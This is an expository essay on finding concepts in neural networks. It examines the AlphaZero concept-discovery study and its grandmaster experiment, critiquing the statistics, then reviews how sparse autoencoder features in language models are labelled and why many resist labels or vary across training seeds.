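McGrath and colleagues also had an algorithm break AlphaZero's activations into recurring patterns without telling it what to look for, and most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones, which they describe as drifting towards alien representations. The lower accuracy may have another explanation, because a network that has already used a fact to choose its move doesn't need to keep that fact in readable form. McGrath and colleagues had allowed that AlphaZero's later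 layers might mostly be choosing moves. Researchers can search the unexplained part of the network for new concepts, but a low probe score doesn't prove that there are any.

### From two lines of play to one vector

Schut and colleagues searched for new concepts in the part of AlphaZero that the earlier study had left unexplained. Probes need labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a concept they don't have, so the researchers used AlphaZero's choices of moves instead.

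The researchers began with two versions of AlphaZero, one rated 75 points above the other on the Elo scale of playing strength. By the standard formula, the stronger version would average about 0.61 points a game against the weaker, counting a draw as half a point. The researchers went through AlphaZero's games and kept the positions where the two versions disagreed about the best move. What the program learned late in training should affect its play in these positions, and late learning is more likely to be sophisticated. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, puts the material at 1,308 games and 3,974 positions.

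For each position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected (its move, the best reply, the next move and so on) and compared it with an inferior line from the same search, which had a lower value or fewer visits. They excluded pairs that were too close, because AlphaZero might have chosen between them more or less arbitrarily. The preprint gives thresholds of 0.20 in value and 10 per cent in visits. The method relies on a guess that there is a reason for each plan, and that the reason is some concept more strongly present throughout the good line than throughout the bad one.

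Let v·z stand for v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + …, which measures how far an activation z lies along a direction v. If z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is the activation after t moves of the inferior one, the problem is to

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t.

The researchers require that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. They try to achieve this by minimising the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, which tends to make most of them exactly zero. They then add more inferior lines, which branch off from the preferred line at its second move, its third and so on, and require v to satisfy the same condition for all of them.

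Taken literally, the formula always has the same useless solution, in which every number in v is zero. Every line then scores zero, so the preferred line scores at least as high as the other, as required, and no vector could be smaller. The preprint's appendix repeats the formula and names the software that solved it, cvxpy, but gives no margin or normalisation that would rule this solution out. The researchers did find nonzero vectors, so their program must have included some such constraint. The usual remedy is to require the preferred line to win by a fixed amount, such as 1. The choice of amount doesn't matter, because doubling it doubles v without changing its direction.

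To see how the method works with that margin, suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and the search gave these two lines.

| | Preferred line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (4, 5, 2) | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 3, 1) |
| After move 2 | (5, 1, 3) | (3, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 1) |

After the first move, the second number differs most between the lines, and the smallest vector that gives a margin of 1 is (0, ⅓, 0). But after the second move, that vector scores the inferior line higher, at ⅔ against ⅓. The smallest vector that gives a margin of at least 1 after both moves is (½, 0, 0). It scores the preferred line 2 and the inferior line 1 after the first move, then 2½ and 1½ after the second. The second comparison rules out a pattern that happened to fit the first, which is why the researchers want many inferior lines.

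A plan can also work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For those cases Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality. This only changes the sign of every number in v, so someone has to look at the chess, not just the mathematics, to tell whether a plan increases one thing or avoids its opposite.

A vector is far more likely to separate the lines by chance in the real network than in the toy case. An activation at layer 19, one of the two layers the researchers concentrated on, has 16,384 numbers. A line twenty moves long, compared with inferior lines that branch off at each of its first fifteen moves, yields about 300 comparisons. With so many more numbers than comparisons, some vector will almost always separate the lines, even if AlphaZero's choice was not based on anything that could be called a concept. A vector that separates them is therefore only a candidate, and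 nearly all the evidence that it represents a concept has to come from other positions.

### Two filters

Schut and colleagues next looked for prototypes of each candidate, which are other positions where the vector scores the preferred line above the inferior one at every step. If the vector represents an idea, the same idea should apply in all these positions. The researchers tested this by using the positions to teach a weaker program.

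The researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero, from partway through its training, as the pupil. For each candidate concept, they chose the latest version that picked the same best move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's prototypes. This gave them a pupil that could play chess but apparently had not learned the concept. They trained it to imitate the finished program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought the pupil to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations to reach through self-play.

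A pupil might improve simply because it has a stronger teacher, so the researchers trained other pupils on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These pupils learned less about the candidate concept than those trained on prototypes, but they also learned less about random positions. This suggests that prototypes are useful training material in general, perhaps because they come from positions where there is an unusual amount to get right. Some of what the pupils gained from prototypes may therefore have had nothing to do with the concept.

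Filtering for teachability removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues report that figure for the rule used to choose the pupil, so some candidates may have been removed because no suitable pupil existed, rather than because a pupil failed to learn them.

The other filter was for novelty, which the researchers didn't want to judge by opinion. Almost any chess idea sounds familiar once someone puts it into words, because the words were made for familiar ideas. Instead, they compared a collection of AlphaZero's games with a collection of grandmasters' games by running 17,184 positions through AlphaZero's network. For each collection, they calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to build all of them.

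| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19 AlphaZero's games needed 412 more directions than human games, or about 5 per cent more, and at layer 23, which feeds the choice of move, they needed about 3 per cent more. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games don't. They argue that the extra directions can't come from greater variety in the raw positions, because the rank of the input is slightly lower for AlphaZero, but I don't think that follows. The rank of the input mostly reflects which pieces ever stand on which squares, and two sets of games can match in this respect and still differ greatly in how often unusual arrangements occur together. The comparison justified looking at these two layers,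 but it can't identify any new concept because it measures only the number of directions, not which directions they are.

In a more specific test, the researchers gave each candidate a novelty score. For each collection, they found the directions that best summarise its activations, in order of importance. They then rebuilt the candidate vector as closely as they could from the first k directions of each collection and measured the squared error. The novelty score is the error with the human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's. If activations had only two numbers, the main direction might be (1, 0) in human games and (0.6, 0.8) in AlphaZero's. A candidate (3, 4) would then leave an error of 4² = 16 with the first direction and none with the second, so its score would be 16. The researchers kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it better for every value of k they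 tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the candidates that had passed the first filter, so of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 passed both.

Passing the second filter is weak evidence that people lack a concept. Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network, so the human set describes how AlphaZero represents the positions that grandmasters reach, not how grandmasters think about them. Players may understand an idea but rarely get to use it because opponents see it coming, in which case it would be rare in human games and score as novel. A concept that people lack can also score as familiar, because a human game may pass through a position full of possibilities that neither player noticed. Game records also leave out some of what players know from books and analysis. The score is a reasonable way to discard concepts that are common in human play, but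 it can't establish that people lack the remaining ones, so the researchers also had to ask people.

### A bishop on g5

One of the puzzles shows the kind of concept that had survived. Chess players name the columns of the board a to h and the rows 1 to 8. On the ninth move, White has a bishop to bring into play. The grandmaster given the puzzle put it on e3, near the centre, as most strong players would. AlphaZero puts it on g5. Black can chase it away at once by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose.

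After this detour, the position is the same as the grandmaster's, with the same player to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. Black castles kingside. The players exchange knights on d4, White's queen captures a pawn there, and a black knight moves to g4, opening a line for Black's bishop to attack the queen. AlphaZero captures the knight with a pawn and lets the bishop take the queen, which nearly everyone would save. It then captures the bishop.

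On the usual scale, White has given up a queen worth nine points for two pieces worth six together, plus the pawn from a moment before. Players usually sacrifice queens to force checkmate or to win the material back quickly. Here White does neither and continues developing pieces, but has the better position because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. With the pawn on h7, the same sacrifice loses. That one-square difference is the reason for the odd bishop move five moves earlier, on move nine.

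Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this puzzle as using tactical motifs against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by placing one's own pieces better. In another prototype of the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to d2 on move 21 to prepare a plan that later gives up the pawn on b4, close to White's own king. The grandmaster missed that too, and said the pawn advance "is not natural".

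The two puzzles share no obvious feature that many other good plans lack. The researchers acknowledge this and say that their descriptions may not fully capture the concept. To understand it better, they graphed how it relates to concepts that already have names. It had positive links with gaining space and with recapturing pieces, which fits the puzzles but would also fit many other chess positions.

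*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger's review on Lichess, gives a more ordinary explanation of the bishop move. Provoking a pawn to weaken the king's position is an old idea, and the review points out that the pawn on h6 also weakens Black's natural plan of advancing the f-pawn, so there is a reason for the move even without the sacrifice. In the blogger's view, strong players often know the relevant concept and notice it in the position, but reject the move because they miss something several moves later. On this reading, the grandmaster is like the child in Edward's example who knows every rule involved in a forced checkmate but can't keep the whole combination in mind. I find this explanation more natural for the puzzle alone. It fits less well with the grandmasters' results on a second set of puzzles, since nobody gets much better at calculating over the course of a short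 study.

### The test with four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom the researchers thank by name in the preprint, though they keep individual results anonymous. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last sets, so the last set wasn't easier by design. Because the puzzles were time-consuming and the players had little time, each player was given different concepts, 13 in all.

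Nobody described the concepts to the players or told them which puzzles belonged together. A player assigned three concepts saw twelve positions and had to work out from AlphaZero's moves that there were patterns and what they were.

| Grandmaster | First set | Last set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

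All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half. Results rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. On the concept with the bishop move, the player went from solving none of four puzzles to two of four.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. The average is correct, since 11 more puzzles were solved across 13 concepts, but the standard error is too small for the other figures. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Because scores change by whole puzzles, the standard error is smallest if five concepts gain two puzzles, three gain one and two lose one. The squares of those changes add up to 25, which gives a variance of (25 − 11²/13)/12, or about 1.31. The standard error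 must therefore be at least √(1.31/13), or about 0.32.

The improvement is probably real, but it is much less certain than the published error suggests. With an error of 0.32, the gain of 0.85 is at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, rather than the seven implied by the published error of 0.12. A distance of 2.7 corresponds to a probability of about 2 per cent if there were no real effect. If one concept had gained four puzzles, another three, and the other six that rose one each, the result would just miss the usual 5 per cent threshold. These calculations also treat the 13 concepts as independent, although the results came from four people who each had good and bad days. Taking the players as the unit, all four would improve one time in sixteen if rises and falls were equally likely.

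The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed before anyone draws statistical conclusions. A bigger problem than the study's size is that it had no comparison group of players who spent the same time on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers did include this comparison for the computer pupils, and it mattered there because a good part of what those pupils learned carried over to positions outside the concept.

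Without it, priming can explain much of the improvement. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player knows that the answer is likely to be a quiet or peculiar move and that the obvious one is probably a trap, and so will consider different moves in the last set and calculate them more seriously. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that players at this level always look for moves that aren't obvious and so should be harder to prime. That is partly fair, but the first grandmaster solved none of the first twelve puzzles and then five of the next twelve, across three different concepts. That jump looks at least as much like working out what kind of answer is wanted as like learning several separate ideas from four examples each.

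Priming could also explain the players' improvement, which the blogger's explanation leaves out. Limited calculation could account for the moves they missed at first, and a better idea of which moves to calculate could account for the ones they found later, without their learning any new concept. A fairly simple experiment could distinguish this from real learning. Researchers could teach a player one concept, then test them on puzzles for that concept and for another they have never studied. If the player improves equally on both, they have picked up a general feeling for AlphaZero's style, but if they improve more on the first, they have learned something about that concept in particular.

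Kramnik's participation also complicates the results, because he had co-authored the 2022 study and had already spent time analysing AlphaZero's games. If he still failed on puzzles at first, that would be slightly better evidence that they contained something new to him, whereas doing well might only mean that he had learned it earlier. The scores are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

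The study counted only AlphaZero's move as correct, so a player who found a different move of equal strength would have been marked wrong. This is less arbitrary than it sounds, because AlphaZero usually judges moves far better than any human, and the researchers had excluded positions where its preference was weak. But McGrath and colleagues found that a strong preference need not mean a better move. They trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and examined the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening in which grandmasters consider two of Black's replies about equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of around 90 per cent, and the other two gave the other reply nearly as much. Those figures are for the networks alone, and AlphaZero's search would correct some of this. Even so, the grandmasters could have learned to imitate some preferences that were particular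 to one training run. Researchers could find out how many of these there were by looking for concepts in a second run and keeping only those that turned up in both.

### Would a new combination be a new concept?

Even if the players did learn something specific, it may have been a new combination of familiar concepts, which is how Schut and colleagues describe much of what they found. They observe that AlphaZero puts less weight on material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. In another of their puzzles, White has the queen and rooks lined up against an exposed king. Most players would continue the attack, but AlphaZero retreats the queen to White's back row to regroup on the other wing, which is the only way to keep an advantage.

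None of this disqualifies the findings. A combination of familiar concepts can itself be a concept, as "houseboat" is, and if a concept is defined by its use, the last set of puzzles was the right sort of test. But people can also recognise a houseboat when they see one. If AlphaZero's vector groups positions in a way that a person can learn, a grandmaster who has learned it should be able to pick out the positions that belong from a mixed set of new ones. The study did not test this. It asked the players to find the best move, and a player can find a good move without knowing what it has in common with the good moves in three other positions.

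The AlphaZero work gives good evidence that a network can contain directions that pick out useful lessons for a weaker program, and that these lessons carry over to positions the program hasn't seen. It gives suggestive evidence that four of the best players in the world became better at finding AlphaZero's moves. It is much less clear whether they learned concepts that no human had before, because the novelty score doesn't measure that and no one directly tested the grouping.

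Others can't rerun the study because AlphaZero's code and games belong to Google DeepMind and the researchers could not release them. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applies the same idea of contrasting good and bad lines to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as sums of a few items from a large learned dictionary, instead of running a separate optimisation for each position. The training favours items that distinguish the better line from the worse. The paper also adds automated checks that the items are relevant. Anyone can download Leela, so other researchers can test the concepts found in it.

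Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, take a different approach to the missing grouping test. They ask language models to explain why one move is better than another, and score each explanation by how well its motif applies to new positions. The best current models did surprisingly badly when asked directly, because they tended to describe surface features of the board. A method called BinProp, which has the models look for properties that appear in one continuation but not the other, nearly tripled the average score without further training. It also found useful motifs in Go, draughts and shogi. BinProp describes motifs in ordinary language, which people can check far more easily than a list of 16,384 numbers, but it is most likely to miss ideas that ordinary language can't express well.

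## What are the features in language models that nobody can label?

The AlphaZero researchers found candidate concepts by comparing good lines of play with worse ones. Most of what a language model writes has no score that would allow such a comparison, so researchers usually start by breaking the model's activations into recurring parts, called features, and then try to work out what each one represents. For many features, neither people nor automated labellers have found a description that predicts when the feature switches on. These features may represent concepts that people lack, but labelling can also fail for more ordinary reasons.

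### Superposition

Single numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because each one often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than its activations have numbers. It gives each concept a direction and lets the directions overlap slightly. An activation x is then a sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where each f is the direction for one concept and each a is the strength of that concept in the input. There are many more directions than numbers in x, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any given input.

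Suppose activations had only two numbers and the network had three concepts in directions 120 degrees apart, with cats at (1, 0), courts at (−0.5, 0.87) and tennis at (−0.5, −0.87). A text about cats, with strength 2, produces the activation (2, 0). Reading it along each direction gives 2 for cats, −1 for courts and −1 for tennis, which is correct if negative readings count as zero. A text about both cats and courts, each with strength 2, produces (1, 1.73), and the readings are 1, 1 and −2. The right concepts show up, but at half their true strength, so overlap does little harm only when few concepts are present at once. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so there is room for a great many directions that barely overlap.

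### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions from the activations alone. It is a separate small network, which researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a longer list z, with one number for each feature:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc and b_enc are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its number in z and adds up the results to rebuild the activation:

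x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which is to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss when features switch on, and λ sets how much.

In the toy example, the three directions add up to zero, so the autoencoder can rebuild (2, 0) exactly in more than one way. It can use cats at strength 2, or cats at 3 with courts and tennis at 1 each. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the first. For the text about cats and courts, an encoder that uses the readings above gives strengths of 1, 1 and 0. The decoder then rebuilds (0.5, 0.87) instead of (1, 1.73), which gives a squared error of 1 and a total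 loss of 1.2.

Many recent autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest numbers in z, a design called TopK. In every version, researchers choose the size of the dictionary in advance, so the number of features is not a count of the model's concepts. One dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-9B turns activations of 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features. Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports that the company's researchers thought even this was orders of magnitude short of a complete set.

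### How features get their labels

Nobody can read the examples for millions of features, so researchers have a language model do most of the labelling. Korznikov and colleagues' procedure is typical. For each feature, they collected up to 15 of the passages that switched it on most strongly and asked GPT-4o-mini for a short description. They then gave a second copy of the model the description, along with 50 other passages that switched the feature on and 50 random ones that did not. Using only the description, the second copy had to identify which passages switched the feature on. The score is the share of passages it classified correctly, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

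Some researchers instead have the second model predict how strongly the feature will respond, then measure how well its predictions correlate with the true values. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines three scores, one of which tests whether the description identifies the right words within a passage. It also samples examples across the full range of response strengths, because a feature's strongest examples can seem much more consistent than the rest.

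A label can score high on the sorting test even if it is too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to one kind of legal citation. The label "legal text" will separate its examples from random passages very well, because few random passages are about law, even though the feature does not respond to most legal text.

### How many features get a good label?

Recent studies give very different impressions, partly because they count different things. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), listed in the table, used a sorting test much like Korznikov and colleagues', with 100 passages of each type.

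| Study | Model | Dictionary size | Scoring method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 73,728 | Sorting test on 200 random features | Mean of 0.90 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Sorting test on all features | Mean of 0.72, with a quarter below 0.62 |
| Kim and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 16,384 | Three human experts, helped by a classifier | 45 to 51 per cent well explained |

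The last row comes closest to answering the question, because people judged whether the descriptions matched the examples. The three experts rated 43 to 46 per cent of the features as noisy, meaning that their examples had no coherent pattern. Another 5 to 9 per cent had a pattern that the automated descriptions missed.

These shares are rough. Each expert gave a final verdict on only about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the other 16,000 or so. Kim and colleagues checked the results against 233 features that one of them had labelled more slowly with help from an AI model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the experts' verdicts scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's only 0.23 to 0.29. The 233 features included many hard cases, so they were a somewhat unfair test of the classifier. The experts did agree that noise was the main problem.

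When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with cut-offs on automated scores, 58 per cent of the features with the reference label "noisy" were misclassified as "well explained".

### Why a label can fail

Sometimes a feature lacks a good label because the labeller has missed the pattern. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores for 100 features of Pythia-1.4B, using one language model to describe the features and another to test the descriptions. When the two models swapped roles, the mean score for the same features changed from 0.551 to 0.669, where 0.5 is chance. People miss patterns too. One of Kim and colleagues' experts rejected the label "missing" for a feature because few of its examples seemed to fit, then noticed that the examples contained paraphrases such as "citation omitted". Another expert said that surface patterns in the text were easier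 to overlook than patterns in meaning.

A feature can also have several meanings. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found one that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, Kafka's *Metamorphosis* and questions about the Autobots, robots in the *Transformers* films. It came from a dictionary of 4,096 features, trained on a Google model that turns whole texts into lists of numbers. In a dictionary of 131,072 features for the same model, the films and the electrical device had separate features. A small dictionary has too few features to give every idea its own, so it may merge ideas that share a word. Someone who saw only the mathematical and electrical examples might look for a deep connection between them.

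Conversely, one concept can be spread over several features. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, give the example of a bird's striped belly, which an autoencoder for images may represent with one feature for stripes and another for bellies. To match a human concept to a group of features, they pick the feature that best matches the images people have marked as showing the concept, set aside the images that feature accounts for, and repeat the search on the rest. These groups matched human concepts better than single features did. The researchers then made pairs of images that differed in just one respect, such as a plain or striped belly, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as they should. Larger dictionaries tended to do worse on this test, though they matched the annotations better.

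The split may follow no sensible boundary. Kim and colleagues describe a feature that responded to "station", "static", "Stanford" and seemingly every other word that begins with "sta", except "state", which had its own feature. Nobody needs a new concept for that group of words. The experts found only 18 to 57 features with splits like this, but they looked only at pairs of features with fairly similar directions.

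Peng and colleagues traced how such gaps can arise. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature responded to nearly all inputs that began with "a". In a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding feature missed about three-quarters of the inputs that began with "ab", because a more specific feature responded to them instead. The gap disappeared in the largest dictionaries. It also disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use more features at once, so it came from the autoencoder's settings, not the model.

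Curved structures cause another problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B represents ages, temperatures and colours on curved shapes, which they call manifolds. Colours, for instance, lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension. An autoencoder's features are straight directions, and they can represent such a surface in two clean ways. A few features can span the whole surface together, in which case no single feature picks out a particular colour, or many features can each cover a small patch. In practice, the researchers found a messy mixture of the two, with many redundant features.

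A single tile of this kind may be very hard to label. It might respond to some dark greens and a few browns, with edges that fall wherever training put them. Bhalla and colleagues warn that someone who inspects it alone may find no meaning, or invent one. They propose looking for groups of features that tend to switch on together or to exclude each other. On artificial data, this method recovered the original shapes. Their evidence that the model uses such shapes is better for some concepts than for others. They report that the model's output changed smoothly as they moved an activation from Wednesday to Thursday, but Gupta and colleagues found abrupt changes between days in the same model. Temperature and colour are safer examples because they are continuous.

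Noise accounts for most of the failures that Kim and colleagues' experts recorded. Some of this noise comes from massive activations, a few extremely large values that language models produce, which can dominate the reconstruction error and so distort what the autoencoder learns. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes a remedy in which the direction of greatest variation bypasses the autoencoder. With this change, the mean label score for the most important features of Pythia-1.4B rose from 0.551 to 0.732 in one arrangement and from 0.669 to 0.743 in the other. The language model was the same throughout, so at least some of the hard-to-label features were artefacts of how the researchers trained the autoencoder.

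The remaining possibility is that a feature tracks a regularity for which people have no concept. Kim and colleagues' experts had no category for such features. They called a feature noisy if they could see no coherent pattern in 20 examples, but someone who lacked a machine-only concept would see no coherent pattern in its examples either. Some of the noisy features could therefore be machine-only concepts, though the study doesn't indicate how many, if any.

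### Are features real units?

All these explanations raise the question of whether a feature is a unit that the language model uses or just a convenient way of dividing up its activations. One way to find out is to retrain the autoencoder with a different seed, the number that determines its random starting weights. If features are real units, the retrained autoencoder should learn the same ones.

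Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the features of the two autoencoders to make the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). Only 42 per cent of features were shared for Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent for autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a given autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight.

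The features found in only one run were harder to label on average, but many had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The nearest counterpart in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words, often in foreign languages. The researchers picked this example for its strong contrast, but it shows that a feature can make sense to people and still depend on the random seed. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

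Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, with 96 autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. These results look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the model was different and the matching rule was looser, comparing only decoder directions. The unstable features switched on less often and had less effect on the model's predictions. They also tended to respond to fragments of text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

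Taken together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not random. Similarly, two people can cover the same floor with square grids laid at different angles, and no line in one grid will match a line in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which they knew the true features. Eighty of these pointed in unrelated directions, and the autoencoders recovered them almost perfectly. The other 20 all lay in a single plane, and the features that the autoencoders found for them reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. An unstable feature may therefore reflect real structure that the autoencoder has divided poorly. If the language model has an unfamiliar concept in such a region, that concept may not correspond to any feature in any of the dictionaries.

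A harsher test of label scores is to compute them for networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models whose weights were random. In many settings, the features' label scores were similar to those for trained models. Even a random network passes on information about the words it receives, so a feature can respond to a particular word and be easy to label. A good label therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned a concept. Stability across seeds better distinguishes trained models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried a random version of GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the features could still get high label scores.

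Korznikov and colleagues made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, each feature's decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. This version's mean label score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. It also did about as well on a test of editing facts. In that test, researchers swap features between "Paris" and "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

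The restriction still left the autoencoder a lot of room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one. That is high for a space of thousands of dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. The encoder was also free to learn when each feature should switch on. With the decoder completely fixed, the autoencoder explained only 58 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for a normal one. The experiment gives good reason to distrust the usual scores, but it doesn't show that the features of a normal autoencoder are random.

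Their experiment with artificial data is more worrying for anyone who hopes to find rare concepts. They built activations, each a list of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 features at a time from a set of 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, even though they explained about 71 per cent of the variation. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. A concept that a language model rarely uses could easily be missing from the dictionary, or mixed into features that represent something else.

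Two studies from October 2026 and one other recent theory are more encouraging about what better tools could find.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, attribute part of the instability to the encoder, which estimates all the strengths in a single step. They replaced it with a procedure that calculates the best strengths for each activation separately. On artificial data, this recovered the true features almost perfectly. On real activations, it raised the similarity of dictionaries from different seeds by 17.6 per cent over the average of six existing methods, but by only 1.9 per cent over the best. The four models tested were all small, so the result may not hold for large ones.

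Peng and colleagues go further and argue that there may be one correct set of features. They prove that if activations are sums of a few directions each, and the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer features per input. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many features for some inputs. They compare this to someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement and coins one word for the pair. That saves a word when describing both together, but describing a tree on its own then takes two words, the one for the pair and another to take the pavement away.

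The theory predicts that even small dictionaries find the most common features and that larger ones keep them. In the experiments, about 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features reappeared in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's lower figures, because the theory guarantees only that common features will be found, and large dictionaries contain many rare ones. But the proof assumes that concepts are directions, so it doesn't cover curved ones. The experiments used models that summarise whole texts, not the inner layers of models that write.

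Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal encoder would represent each curved concept with a small, fixed group of features, provided that the dictionary contains such a group and its directions overlap little. Real autoencoders fall short of this, but the result suggests that it may often be better to label a group of features than a single one.

### What a missing label is evidence of

An unlabelled feature is a part of a model's activations, as divided up by one method, that one set of labellers couldn't describe. It becomes more interesting as researchers rule out ordinary explanations. They can try other labellers, see whether a larger dictionary splits the feature into familiar parts, and check whether it makes sense as part of a group. They can also retrain the autoencoder with new seeds to see whether the feature reappears, and repeat the procedure on a network with random weights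 to see whether similar features appear there. Changing the feature's strength should also affect what the model writes, since otherwise the model may not be using it.

These checks would probably remove most candidates. Stable features are easier to label than unstable ones (they got 4.5 times as many perfect scores in Gerasimov and colleagues' study), so features that are hard to label are more likely than average to depend on the seed. If a feature passed every check, researchers would still need to test whether people lack the concept or only a word for it, by having them study examples of the feature and then try to sort new ones. None of the studies described here ran this test on an unlabelled feature. In biological and medical models, researchers can also check a feature against measurements of the body.

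A model could have concepts that humans lack even if every feature in an autoencoder's dictionary had a label. Autoencoders miss rare features, and a concept may be spread over several features that each have a familiar label.

### Familiar labels on unfamiliar concepts

A label can also hide a concept that differs from ours. The title of Ronge and colleagues' paper refers to a feature labeled "coffee" that also responds to coffins. The cause may be only a shared spelling, but the mismatch would barely affect the label's score on the sorting test. Suppose that 5 of the 50 passages that activate the feature are about coffins. The label "coffee" gets those 5 wrong and could get the other 95 passages in the test right, for a score of 0.95. The coffin passages are the best evidence of how the model's grouping differs from the human one.

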